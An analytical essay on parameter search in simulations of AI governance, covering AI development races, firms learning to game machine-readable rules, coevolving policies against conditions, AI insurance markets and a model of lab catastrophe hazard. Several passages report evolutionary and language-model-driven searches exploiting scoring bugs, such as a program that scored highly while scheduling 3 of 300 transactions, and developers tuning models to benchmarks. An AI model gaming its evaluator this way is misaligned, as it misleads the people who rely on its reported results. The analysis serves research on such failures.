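Stonedahl and Wilensky's Anasazi search tried at most 3,000 settings. An analyst who tries the same number of random settings has a 95% chance of hitting any given regime that fills at least one thousandth of the parameter space, and also gets a fair estimate of the regime's size. With that many settings, a genetic algorithm is worth using only to find rarer regimes.

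Regimes can easily be rarer than that when they depend on many parameters. Suppose a regime occurs only when each of ten parameters lies in a particular 30% of its range. It then fills 0.3<sup>10</sup> of the space, or about six millionths. Random sampling would need about 170,000 settings on average to find it once, and about 500,000 for a 95% chance. With 15 replicates per setting and one second per run, half a million settings would take a single computer almost three months.

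A genetic algorithm does no better than random sampling if nearly every setting gets the same score, as the earlier crossover example showed. That happens here if the fitness is 1 inside the regime and 0 outside, because a setting that meets nine of the ten conditions scores no better than one that meets none. Either method would then have about a 2% chance of finding the regime after trying 3,000 settings.

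A search needs far fewer tries with a graded score, such as the number of conditions that a setting meets. A random setting meets three of the ten conditions on average. A simple hill climber redraws one randomly chosen parameter at a time and keeps the change unless it lowers the score. Starting from a setting that meets three conditions, it would need about 86 tries on average to meet all ten.

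That comparison is too favorable to guided search in two ways. First, an analyst who could count how many conditions a setting meets would already know where the regime is, so in practice the score has to come from the simulation's output. Second, if each condition raises the score separately, the hill climber is enough. Crossover helps when good values occur in different settings and are useful only in combination, like the high audit rate and the high fine in the earlier example.

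For the race model, the analyst can build a graded score from payoffs without using the formulas. Each setting needs three short runs, one with everyone safe, one with everyone unsafe, and one with half the developers using each strategy. The first two runs show how much more developers earn when all are safe than when all are unsafe. The third shows how much more the unsafe developers earn than the safe ones. Both differences are positive only in the middle regime, so the smaller of the two can serve as the score. The table gives payoffs divided by what developers earn when everyone is safe.

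| Unsafe speed | Disaster probability | Gain if all are safe | Advantage of unsafe developers | Graded score | All-or-nothing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | −3.0 | 5.5 | −3.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.75 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |

The first two settings are equally bad under the all-or-nothing score, but the graded score shows that the second is much closer and that raising the disaster probability helps.

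The final share of unsafe developers would be a poor substitute because, when developers copy success reliably, it is close to 0 on one side of the upper boundary and close to 1 on the other. It therefore changes only when the search is very near the boundary, while payoffs change gradually across the whole space.

Even with a good score, many settings tie for the worst case. The highest possible score is 0.4, and every setting where s(1 − p<sub>r</sub>) equals 0.6 reaches it. For example, a speed of 1.5 with a disaster probability of 0.6 scores the same as a speed of 5 with a disaster probability of 0.88. Repeated searches would return different settings, and an analyst who ran only one search might report its result as the single most dangerous race.

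### The same race on a network

So far, any developer could race against any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) puts the developers on networks, where each competes with and copies only its neighbours. It keeps the safe and unsafe strategies but leaves out the conditional one.

They varied three parameters on a grid: the unsafe speed from 1 to 5 in steps of 0.25, and the disaster and detection probabilities from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. They also compared races of 100 rounds with races of a million rounds. They kept the prize, the market income, the safety cost and the strength of imitation fixed.

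For short races, their map of speeds and disaster probabilities has 357 settings at those spacings. By the formulas, 92 of them (26%) are in the middle regime, close to its 27% share of the whole space. A grid is therefore adequate here, and a genetic algorithm would have added nothing because only two parameters vary per map.

The simulations took a lot of computation because their results depended partly on chance, so each setting had to be run many times. On the most realistic networks, Cimpeanu and colleagues generated ten examples of each type and ran every setting 25 times on each example, or 250 runs per setting for each type. Each run had 1,000 developers and lasted 10,000 generations.

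On a square lattice, where every developer has four neighbours, the results nearly matched the formulas. They differed on scale-free networks, where most developers have a few connections and a few hubs have very many. In short races on these networks, safe behaviour spread through much of the regime where the formulas predict unsafe behaviour. This effect was stronger when a developer's neighbours tended to be connected to each other. In long races, scale-free networks produced more risk-taking, mostly where it was beneficial but sometimes where it was not.

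This is probably because developers copy hubs, and a hub then races against neighbours that use its own strategy. At a speed of 1.5 and a disaster probability of 0.6, a hub whose neighbours have copied it earns 50 from each race if it is safe and 30 if it is unsafe. With dozens of neighbours, the difference adds up, so others come to copy the safe hub.

This depends on hubs earning more in total because they compete in more races. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's payoff by its number of neighbours, the results were nearly the same as on the lattice. The shape of the network therefore matters less than whether being in many markets makes a company richer and more widely imitated.

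Hubs also make the population easier to steer. Cimpeanu and colleagues made some developers permanently safe, starting with the best connected. In the middle regime of a short race, making the hubs safe sharply reduced unsafe behaviour among the rest. In a long race, making only the largest hub safe, one developer in a thousand, was usually enough to make everyone safe, even where developers would have earned more by taking risks. When any developer could race any other, making 10% of them permanently safe had very little effect.

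Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude that regulation may be less necessary than the original model suggests, because real networks of firms are unequal. But they simulated a thousand developers, and only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI. Those companies may all compete directly with each other, which is closer to the original model.

Searching over speeds and probabilities in the original model could not have found these shifts, because the network is part of the model's structure. An analyst can add a switch between a few network types, but someone has to think of those types first. Other papers change other parts of the structure. *Trust or Check?* (2026) adds users whose trust depends on how a developer has behaved, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) makes the risk of disaster grow as AI capabilities outrun safety. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an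 Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) begins to test whether people would behave like the developers in either model.

### Sanctions, rewards and promises

Regulating only the middle regime requires knowing where it is. Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, acknowledges that the data needed to estimate risks and gains are usually missing early in a technology's development. Two extensions of the short race therefore model what happens when a policy applies in the wrong regime.

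In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) let safe developers give up some of their own speed to punish unsafe rivals by slowing them down. If each side loses at least as much speed as the unsafe developer had, neither can finish. Then, throughout the middle regime, imitation selects the safe developers who punish.

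Sanctions that slow an unsafe developer a lot and the punisher only a little cause problems in the low-risk regime. Suppose a sanction reduces the unsafe developer's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7. The punisher now wins the race, so safety spreads even where everyone would have earned more by taking risks. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation.

Rewards avoid that problem. A developer can give up some of its own speed (the cost) to make a safe rival faster (the gain), which moves the upper boundary to 1 − (1 + gain − cost)/(3s), where s is the unsafe speed. With an unsafe speed of 1.5, a gain of 1 and a cost of 0.5, the boundary falls from 0.78 to 0.67. But in the middle regime, rewards usually reduce unsafe behaviour less than sanctions do. Developers who give rewards also remain rare, because they earn less than safe developers who only receive them.

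The second extension lets developers promise to be safe. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) apply sanctions only to developers who break that promise. Those who decline to make it can take risks freely. In the simulations, developers mostly declined when the risk was low, and safe behaviour dominated when the risk was higher, so a regulator would not need to know the regime in advance.

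The promises work because developers who make them take precautions only when their rival has also promised, so a developer gains no head start by refusing to promise. If sanctions are weak, some developers promise and then cheat.

This result has the same weakness as the advice for long races, because "low risk" means low enough for the developers to gain on average. A developer that declines to promise suffers only from its own disaster. If disasters also harm the public, the developers who opt out may be the ones a regulator most needs to reach.

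## Oversight regimes: firms that learn to game a rule

In the race models, a developer is either safe or unsafe. Many real rules instead set a threshold, and firms can learn how close to it they can operate. Xufeng He's *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* simulates 80 firms that do this in a market not specific to AI. The main question is what happens when a regulator replaces a vague rule with a machine-readable one, which software can check automatically. Such a rule is easier to follow, but it also shows firms exactly where the threshold is.

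### Seven ways to respond to a rule

Each firm has a score for how risky its conduct really is, and it complies if that score is at or below a threshold that starts at 0.58. In each of 240 periods, the firm chooses one of seven actions. Each action has a target margin, which is how far below the threshold the firm aims to be.

| Action | Target margin | Compliance cost | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcompliance | 0.220 | 0.210 | 0.030 |
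| Ordinary compliance | 0.120 | 0.145 | 0.060 |
| Lean compliance | 0.070 | 0.105 | 0.085 |
| Boundary testing | 0.028 | 0.065 | 0.125 |
| Aggressive edge | 0.008 | 0.042 | 0.165 |
| Loophole shifting | 0.040 | 0.052 | 0.205 |
| Open noncompliance | −0.030 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

Xufeng He chose these numbers to make the mechanism easy to inspect and did not estimate them from any industry. The simulation therefore assumes that firms have an incentive to do harm, since the cheaper actions are mostly the more harmful ones. It can only show how far each kind of oversight lets firms act on that incentive.

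The firms learn by Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each firm keeps a table that gives every action a value in every situation. A situation combines how close the firm last appeared to be to the threshold, how strict enforcement is, and how much harm the market has recently caused. After each period, the firm updates the value of the action it took:

new value = old value + α × (reward + γ × best value in the next situation − old value)

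Here α is the learning rate and γ is the weight on future rewards. The reward is profit after compliance costs, expected penalties, the cost of changing course and damage to the firm's reputation. Suppose a firm values boundary testing at 2, and the reward plus the weighted future value comes to 3. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new value is 2.1. Firms also copy profitable rivals, and the model assumes they copy more readily when the rule is machine-readable.

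### Five regimes and two measures

The regulator sees only a noisy signal of a firm's conduct, so Xufeng He measures crowding near the threshold in two ways. Boundary conduct is the share of firms whose actual risk is legal but within 0.045 of the threshold, and boundary signal is the share that appear to be in that band.

Two of the five regimes never change their rules. One has a vague rule and the other a machine-readable rule. The remaining three also use machine-readable rules, but revise them:

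- Under ordinary updating, the regulator adjusts the threshold and the audit rate when it observes more harm or more crowding.
- The learning regulator uses Q-learning to choose between tightening the threshold, relaxing it, auditing more, auditing less and doing nothing.
- The anti-gaming regulator also updates its rules, but adds some randomness to its audits and an outcome check, which triggers intervention when a noisy and partly delayed measure of harm is too high. Its expected number of audits stays within the existing budget.

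The table gives averages over 30 runs per regime, using the last 30% of each run. The final column is an index of how much the regulator changed its rules.

| Regime | Boundary conduct | Boundary signal | Harm | Violations | Rule changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague, fixed | 0.367 | 0.281 | 0.175 | 0.223 | 0 |
| Machine-readable, fixed | 0.411 | 0.403 | 0.202 | 0.271 | 0 |
| Ordinary updating | 0.409 | 0.399 | 0.194 | 0.224 | 0.244 |
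| Learning regulator | 0.382 | 0.375 | 0.183 | 0.185 | 3.111 |
| Anti-gaming | 0.380 | 0.373 | 0.177 | 0.211 | 0.200 |

Making the fixed rule machine-readable increased boundary conduct by about 4 percentage points and harm by about 15%. The signal rose by 12 points, mostly because the firms became easier to observe. A regulator who looked only at the signal would have thought the change in behaviour was nearly three times as large as it was.

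Part of the rise in harm follows from how the model defines a machine-readable rule. The model assumes that such a rule gives the regulator a clearer signal, but also makes firms adjust faster, copy each other more and do more harm through loopholes. When Xufeng He improved only the signal, boundary conduct was 0.376 and harm 0.179, not far above their levels under the vague rule. The effect would therefore probably be much smaller if clearer rules did not speed up imitation or make loopholes more harmful.

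### What reduced the harm

Ordinary updating reduced harm by 4% but barely changed boundary conduct. The average difference from the fixed machine-readable rule was −0.002, small enough to be due to chance. When the threshold changed, many firms adjusted their conduct to match.

The learning regulator did better on harm and had the fewest violations, but its index of rule changes was about thirteen times that of ordinary updating. Xufeng He suggests that the regulator may have had too little training and that its reward did not fully reflect the value of stable rules. The result is weak evidence against learning regulators in general.

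The anti-gaming design reduced harm the most, almost entirely because of its outcome check. In a separate set of runs, harm was 0.177 with the full design, 0.179 without the random element and 0.197 without the outcome check. With neither addition but a third more audits, harm was 0.196.

The harm of 0.177 is about what the vague rule produced without updating, so the design only roughly cancels the harm that machine-readable rules added. The case for machine-readable rules therefore depends on benefits the harm score doesn't measure, such as more consistent enforcement. The outcome check also requires the regulator to observe harm in time. It could work for frequent consumer complaints about an AI product, but would do little against a rare catastrophe that comes without warning.

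*Slippery Fish*, by Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, describes a field trial in Chile of audits of vendors who sold fish illegally. Audits that were predictable or very frequent worked less well because the vendors learned to exploit loopholes. The small effect of randomness in the simulation may seem surprising given this result, but the trial varied the timing and frequency of visits, while the simulation randomised how close to the threshold a firm had to be to attract attention. The trial supports the general idea that firms learn how enforcement works, but does not test the simulation's design.

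### What the 96 settings could reveal

For the Latin hypercube analysis, Xufeng He averaged the runs at each of the 96 settings, then fitted a straight-line relationship between the seven parameters and each outcome. The table gives the four largest standardised coefficients for two outcomes. A coefficient of 0.78 means that the outcome rises by 0.78 standard deviations when the parameter rises by one.

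| Boundary conduct | Coefficient | Harm | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| How machine-readable the rule is | 0.780 | How machine-readable the rule is | 0.769 |
| Level of harm the regulator aims for | 0.240 | Firms' learning rate | −0.392 |
| Strength of outcome check | −0.125 | Strength of imitation | 0.352 |
| Strength of imitation | 0.105 | Strength of outcome check | −0.144 |

Both outcomes depend most on how machine-readable the rule is. Firms that learned faster caused less harm. They may have discovered sooner that the worst actions brought penalties, but the coefficient doesn't show whether this is the reason.

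The outcome check has a small coefficient, even though it accounted for most of the anti-gaming design's effect. One likely reason is that its effect depends on other settings. The check matters only when harm exceeds the regulator's target, and a linear fit averages its effect over settings where it seldom triggers. The fit explains 93% of the variation in harm but only 75% of the variation in boundary conduct, so interactions and nonlinear effects could account for some of the rest.

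Xufeng He reports no change of sign in this analysis, but the method was unlikely to find one because it gives each parameter a single coefficient for the whole space. If a stronger outcome check reduced harm in most settings and increased it in a few, its coefficient would still be negative. A single coefficient could also hide thresholds. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* presents a theoretical model of a regulator and a firm that can redesign a banned practice. In that model, extra monitoring stops the endless redesign only once investment passes a certain level. Below that level, it may just add to the enforcement workload.

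A separate check widened the band used to measure boundary conduct from the usual 0.045 to 0.080. The anti-gaming design reduced boundary conduct by 0.032 with the usual band but increased it by 0.001 with the wider one. The wider band includes firms that choose lean compliance, whose target margin is 0.070, so moving firms from open noncompliance to lean compliance raises the wider measure. Machine-readable rules still increased boundary conduct with the wider band, but the increase shrank to 0.012.

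An analyst should search directly for reversals, which are settings where the anti-gaming design does more harm than the fixed machine-readable rule. For each setting, the analyst would run both designs with the same random numbers and subtract the fixed rule's harm score from the anti-gaming design's. A genetic algorithm could search for settings that maximise this difference. A setting would count as a reversal if the difference were still clearly positive in runs with new random numbers.

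### The artefact that a search would have found

In an earlier version of the model, Xufeng He did not properly separate conduct from the signal. The model defined a firm's position relative to the threshold, and reducing the noise in the signal could make firms appear to crowd together even when their behaviour had hardly changed.

Suppose every firm's actual risk is exactly in the middle of the band, 0.0225 below the threshold. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.06, only 29% of the signals fall inside the band. If the standard deviation drops to 0.01, 98% do. No firm's risk has changed, but an analyst who treats the signal as a measure of conduct would report a large increase in gaming. In the current version, each firm's actual risk is a separate quantity that changes gradually, so noise in the signal cannot by itself create crowding in the conduct measure. The noise can still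 influence what firms do, because they learn partly from the signal.

In the earlier version, a genetic algorithm set to maximise crowding could have done so by turning the noise down. One searching for the policy with the least crowding could have turned the noise up, which is in effect a policy of not monitoring firms. Rerunning the simulation with new random numbers would not expose either mistake, because the program produces the effect on every run.

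Evolutionary searches often exploit errors like this. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects dozens of examples of searches that surprised their designers. One search was meant to evolve software for stopping aircraft gently on a carrier. It found that an enormous braking force produced a number too large for the computer to store. The program recorded that number as zero, so the simulated landing got a perfect score for gentleness.

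The problem persists in recent searches that use language models to write and improve programs. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that scored five times the baseline on a scheduling task but had scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions. In another task, a simulator calculated the cost of a data-transfer plan from figures in the plan itself, so wrong figures could make the cost appear low. Rerunning the simulator gave the same low cost, and only comparing the plan with the real network revealed the error. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports similar loopholes, including some that arose when a condition had to hold everywhere but a program checked it only at separate points.

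A search over parameters can change only the numbers that the analyst exposes, so it has less freedom than a search over programs. But the amount of noise could easily be one of those numbers, and even a correct measure can be a bad target. If every firm in the current model chose open noncompliance and settled 0.030 above the threshold, boundary conduct would be zero, because that measure counts only legal conduct. A search that minimised boundary conduct could therefore select a regime in which every firm breaks the rule and harm is at its highest.

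The analyst should score harm instead, and keep the noise and the width of the band fixed during the search. As a further check, the analyst can keep the firms' conduct from a finished run and recompute the score with different measurement settings. Any change in the score must then come from the measurement.

### Private tests of AI models

Dave and colleagues ran this kind of check on their simulated market for AI models. Their main experiment compared public benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do, with private ones, whose questions and scoring weights the evaluator keeps secret. Secrecy is meant to stop developers from training for the test. In the runs with language models, secrecy narrowed the gap between scores and user satisfaction on 10 of 13 benchmarks but widened it on the other three.

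One of the three was a clinical reasoning test that mainly measures medical knowledge. Developers in the simulation are better at reasoning than at knowledge, because most benchmarks reward reasoning. The private version of the test gives slightly more weight to reasoning, so scores rise even though the models are no more useful to people who need medical knowledge.

Dave and colleagues then rescored the developers' final abilities from each run with both the public and the private weights. This reproduced the direction of the change on all 13 benchmarks. In the rule-based runs, the change of weights accounted for 93–96% of the shift, so secrecy changed the measurement far more than it changed developers' behavior. When the private tests had the same weights as the public ones, no benchmark's gap widened consistently.

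The modellers set the private weights by hand, so the three benchmarks are examples of what could go wrong, not predictions about real tests. The results also depend on which benchmarks exist at the start. When these included a test of specialist knowledge, the gap for clinical reasoning never widened in the rule-based runs.

A genetic algorithm that searched for large gaps in this model would probably favour short, noisy tests, because the simulation publishes each developer's best score so far. If a developer's ability stays the same over 40 noisy measurements, the best score will on average be about 2.2 standard deviations too high. This could still be a useful finding, since the rule imitates how real developers report their results. The analyst therefore has to know why the measure behaves this way before calling the result an artefact.

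### Searching over policies and conditions together

Mills and colleagues searched for failures in their simulated cloud, improved the design, and searched again. An analyst could automate this cycle by simultaneously evolving policies and the conditions they face. The following design for the rule-gaming model is a proposal and was not part of the original study.

Let p be a policy, made up of the harm target, the randomness in audits and the strength of the outcome check. Let q be the conditions, made up of the firms' learning rate, the strength of imitation and consumers' aversion to risk. If H(p, q) is the average harm over several replicates, the problem is:

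min<sub>p</sub> max<sub>q</sub> H(p, q)

The solution is the policy whose worst case is the least bad. To rule out trivial solutions, the analyst should first keep the rule machine-readable, fix the audit budget and limit the share of firms that face intervention. Otherwise, the search would probably choose a vague rule, because H does not include the drawbacks of vagueness, and it would choose as many audits and interventions as possible.

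The hypercube coefficients suggest that harm is highest when imitation is strong and firms learn slowly. If that is true under every policy, the worst conditions are always in the same corner of the parameter space. The three conditions have only eight combinations of extreme values, so the analyst can try all eight with a range of policies before evolving anything. A two-sided search is worth considering only if different policies have different worst conditions, or if the worst conditions lie between the extremes.

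For the full search, suppose the analyst keeps 20 policies and 20 sets of conditions, and runs every pairing three times. That takes 1,200 runs per generation, or 60,000 over 50 generations. The algorithm scores each policy by its highest harm under any set of conditions, and each set of conditions by the harm it causes under the five best policies. It then applies selection, crossover and mutation separately to the policies and the sets of conditions. Xufeng He's full set of experiments included at least 816 runs and took 593 seconds, or about 0.73 seconds per run. At that speed, the search would take about twelve hours.

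Keeping policies and market conditions separate is important because an individual that combined them would have only one score, and the search could not lower harm for one half while raising it for the other. Lehre and Lin (2024), in *Overcoming Binary Adversarial Optimisation with Competitive Coevolution*, proved that separation can greatly reduce the number of steps a search needs. On a simple problem where designs have to pass tests, a standard evolutionary algorithm needs exponentially many steps to get near the solution, while one that alternates between improving the design and the test needs only polynomially many, given a low mutation rate and enough offspring. But in their problem a harder test is harder for every design, so progress has a clear direction. This may not hold for policies and market conditions.

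### How the two sides can go in circles

Suppose there are only two policies and two sets of conditions, with these made-up levels of harm:

| | Conditions X | Conditions Y |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Policy B | 0.22 | 0.18 |

Policy A is better under conditions X, so A spreads. But A does badly under conditions Y, so Y spreads. Policy B is better under Y and replaces A, which makes X the more harmful set of conditions again. The search can repeat this cycle forever, even though the analyst should choose B, whose worst case is 0.22 compared with 0.24 for A.

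Hemberg, Rosen and colleagues (2016), in *Detecting tax evasion*, evolved tax-avoidance schemes against audit policies and saw such cycles. A scheme scored well if it produced a large deductible loss with little chance of an audit, and an audit policy received the opposite score. When audit policies could cover every kind of suspicious transaction in the model, the auditors won quickly. The researchers then forced each policy to ignore one kind. Schemes that used the ignored kind spread until the auditors switched to covering it and left a different kind unwatched, and the cycle repeated.

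Real firms and regulators may also cycle like this, each adapting to the other. But a cycle between generations of a genetic algorithm shows only that the search keeps switching between policies, because a generation does not represent a year in the simulated market.

The usual remedy is an archive of past opponents, which *Substitution of the Fittest* (2021) traces to a 1997 method called the Hall of Fame. If the archive contains both X and Y, the search scores A at 0.24 and B at 0.22 in every generation, and B stays ahead. Another remedy, which takes more computation, is to search separately for each policy's worst conditions. Testing 500 sets of conditions per policy instead of 20 would take 1.5 million runs, or about thirteen days on one computer.

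Two-sided searches can also stall when some conditions are so bad that every policy scores equally poorly, because selection then has no basis for favoring one policy over another. Hemberg and colleagues warn of the same problem when audits become so strict that no scheme can pass. The analyst could instead score conditions by avoidable harm, which is a policy's harm minus the harm of the best known policy under the same conditions.

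Whichever method the analyst uses, they should search again for the conditions under which the final policies perform worst, then run fresh replicates under those conditions. They should also try random sampling with the same number of runs as the genetic algorithm. When Oved and colleagues gave independent sampling as much computation as evolutionary search with language models, evolutionary search was better by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons. In the rule-gaming model, 60,000 runs would cover 200 random policies under 100 random sets of conditions, with three replicates each. With only six parameters to search, random sampling may well be good enough.

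## Incidents: insured losses and shared catastrophe

In the rule-gaming model, firms cause some harm in every period, so a few dozen runs give a good estimate of the average. Serious AI incidents may be absent from most runs, but a single one can decide how a run ends. Two recent models handle this differently. The simulation in *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* generates individual incidents and follows the losses through a market. Gan's model of competing AI labs calculates the probability of a catastrophe that would ruin every lab, without simulating any incidents.

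### How a failed task becomes a bankruptcy

In the insurance simulation, 300 firms can buy AI services from four vendors and insure their losses with four private insurers. A backstop insurer is available to high-risk firms that find no acceptable private offer. Each run covers 300 days in three-day rounds. A language model makes the firms' decisions, which may not resemble those of real managers.

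The incidents come from tests of actual software. The modellers had an AI agent carry out 68,058 office tasks, such as editing documents, cleaning up files and drafting emails. A program checked the results for errors and rule violations. A formula then turns each firm's failures in a round into a loss:

loss = task loss × vendor risk × (0.45 + 0.70 × dependence on AI) × 3.35 × 0.70 × tail multiplier

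Vendor risk ranges from 0.62 to 1.10, so the same failure costs a client of the riskiest vendor 77% more than a client of the safest. The tail multiplier is 1 for ordinary failures and rises to 13 for the worst. The two constants scale the losses to the firms' size.

Losses also change what firms do next. A firm's memory of its losses fades by 12% per round, so half of it remains after about 16 days. Large losses cause panic, especially in uninsured firms. Panic makes firms more reluctant to adopt AI and raises the price of insurance. It spreads through a network in which each firm watches about 12 others in its own sector and four in other sectors.

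An insurer pays only if the firm's policy covers its current vendor and the incident is serious enough. It pays an agreed share of the loss (about 62% at the largest private insurer), up to the policy limit and whatever capital the insurer can spare. Suppose a firm with $40,000 in cash loses $60,000. The $20,000 shortfall would bankrupt it without insurance, but a payout of about $37,000 lets it survive.

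The firm survives only because the simulation pays claims before checking for bankruptcy. If the payout arrived one round later, the firm would already have failed. The modellers acknowledge this and suggest testing delayed and disputed claims.

### Insurance helps if firms buy it

The modellers ran the market with and without insurance under three random seeds, using the same incidents in both versions. They also replaced the language model with explicit rules and reran the insured market. The table gives averages over the seeds.

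| | No insurance | Insurance | Insurance, rule-based firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI at the end | 75.0% | 84.4% | 75.8% |
| Firms with insurance at the end | 0% | 82.1% | 41.4% |
| Bankruptcies | 4.33 | 1.33 | 4.67 |

Insurance mainly led firms to adopt AI earlier. Averaged over the run, the share of firms using AI was 26 to 30 percentage points higher with insurance, but by the end the gap was 6 to 13 points. A search that scored only the final day would miss most of the effect.

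The bankruptcy figures are based on few cases, with 13 firms failing across the three uninsured runs and four across the insured ones. Rule-based firms in a market with insurance failed about as often as language-model firms in a market without it, probably because fewer than half of the rule-based firms were insured. The modellers did not report a rule-based market without insurance, so the comparison does not show how much insurance helps rule-based firms.

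### Fourteen tests on one seed

For the sensitivity analysis, the modellers changed one mechanism at a time and reran both markets. They used only seed 42, which gave a final adoption gap of 5.92 percentage points at the default settings. The table shows the gap after each change.

| Mechanism | Lower setting | Higher setting |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain from AI | 10.91 | 8.89 |
| Severity of losses | 11.54 | 6.24 |
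| Price of insurance | 7.15 | 6.76 |
| Protection from insurance | 6.87 | 3.85 |
| Density of the network | 12.59 | 12.21 |
| Sensitivity to panic | 8.20 | 8.28 |
| Persistence of memory | 7.80 | 9.24 |

Insurance increased adoption in all fourteen tests and never increased bankruptcies, although at the higher price it did not reduce them either. This is reasonable evidence that small changes do not reverse the effect.

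The sizes are much harder to interpret. For six of the seven mechanisms, the gap grew whether the modellers turned the setting up or down. A sparser network and a denser one both doubled it. The most likely explanation is that seed 42 happens to give a small gap at the default settings, and that any small change makes the run unfold differently. The other two seeds gave gaps of 8.93 and 13.38 at the default settings. Ranking the mechanisms by importance would require several seeds for each setting.

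The tests also left out the conditions most likely to overturn the result. They did not vary the tail multiplier, the policy limits or how serious an incident must be before an insurer pays. Because each test changed only one mechanism, none combined expensive insurance with severe losses. A genetic algorithm could vary all of these at once and search for settings where insurance increases bankruptcies.

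The simulation has no event in which one vendor's faulty update hits all of its clients at once, so even that search could not produce one. Insurers can pay for scattered losses out of everyone's premiums, but a shared failure could exhaust their capital. In the reported runs, insurers collected $7.8 million, paid out $4.7 million and increased their capital by about 10%. An analyst would have to add vendor-wide failures to the model before searching over their frequency and size.

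### A hazard that every lab shares

Gan's model has equations and no simulated population. It follows three labs through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over this period. The monthly hazard, meaning the rate at which a catastrophe occurs if none has happened yet, is:

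λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e<sup>−S</sup>

Here h(F) is the danger of having a model of capability F in use. This danger lasts as long as the model does. The second term is the danger of training more capable models, and it grows with the speed of progress. The stock of safety knowledge, S, reduces both dangers. In Gan's baseline, a year of safety research cuts the later hazard by about 64%.

Adding up the hazard over the takeoff period gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e<sup>−H</sup>. A probability of 75% corresponds to an H of about 1.39. Slowing down raises H because the labs spend more months at each level of capability, but it also lowers H because they reach each level knowing more about safety. In the baseline, the gain in knowledge has the larger effect.

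A common rule would set the same research share for every lab, at the level that maximises their joint payoff. Under that rule, another month of delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025. A racing lab would need a reduction of 0.083, 33 times as much, because it counts only a third of the hazard it adds and because delay lowers its chance of winning a commercial prize.

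| | Share of compute for research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No advantage from arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The 18 months are an input to the model, and the 69 months are a result. Gan took the length of a full-speed takeoff, its 75% risk and the number of companies from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals. Gan also took a 40% risk under strict safety regulation from the proposals and used it to work out how quickly safety research reduces the hazard. AI Futures Project offered these figures "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff. Gan assumed most of the other inputs, such as the 50% research share, and describes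 the result as a scenario, not an estimate.

The 69-month figure also depends on compute doubling every six months, whatever the labs do. By the end, each lab would have about 2,900 times as much compute as at the start, so 0.06% of it would be enough to finish the work. If slower progress led labs to buy fewer chips, finishing under the same rule would take much longer.

### An accord that leaves speed alone

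Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. Each company agreed to set up internal safety controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

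According to Gan, the accord will not slow the race, because it leaves each lab free to choose how much compute it spends on research. It could still reduce risk by increasing safety work. If every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25% of compute, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. Labs would offset part of the benefit by racing harder, raising research from 50% to 75% of compute. The same safety share under a common rule would cut the risk to about 4%.

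The claim about speed follows almost directly from how Gan represents the accord. Audits in the simulation can affect safety work but can't delay a release. If a real auditor's objections held up a new model for three months, the accord would slow development after all.

### When the model does not fit

No one has measured how strongly the market would reward a lab for finishing early. Gan therefore assumes that racing labs devote 50% of their compute to research and solves for the reward that would make them do so, though for some inputs no such reward exists.

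This happens when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%. The labs then have so little reason to hold back that they would go past 50% even if finishing early did not improve their chance of winning the prize. Only a penalty for finishing early could keep them at 50%.

The fit also fails when the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. The same total danger is then packed into fewer months, so a lab that speeds up avoids more exposure. With a nine-month takeoff, a lab whose rivals choose 50% would do better by either slowing almost to a stop or going as fast as possible.

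The race continues in both cases. When Gan keeps the reward at its baseline value, the labs race at the maximum of 95% of compute. Labelling every failed fit "no race" would create a regime boundary at 13 months, with labs racing on both sides of it. Failing to reproduce a 50% research share does not mean that a real 12-month takeoff would differ in kind. The boundary would reflect a conflict between Gan's assumptions, and it would move if the assumed share changed.

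Refitting can also hide effects. When Gan refits the reward for takeoffs of 18, 24 and 36 months, the risk under racing is 75% every time, because the reward is fitted to produce that figure. With the reward held at its baseline value, the risk falls from 75% to 70% and then 66%. A search should therefore treat the reward as one of its parameters instead of refitting it at every setting. It should also record failed fits and crashed runs separately from results.

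### One run in a thousand

Gan can calculate a small probability directly, but a simulation that produces individual incidents must be run many times to observe a rare one. If an incident occurs in one run per thousand, an analyst needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The same arithmetic applies to finding a rare regime with random settings.

Seeing an incident once is also much easier than measuring its frequency. If one policy leads to disaster in one run per thousand and another in two per thousand, an analyst would need about 24,000 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

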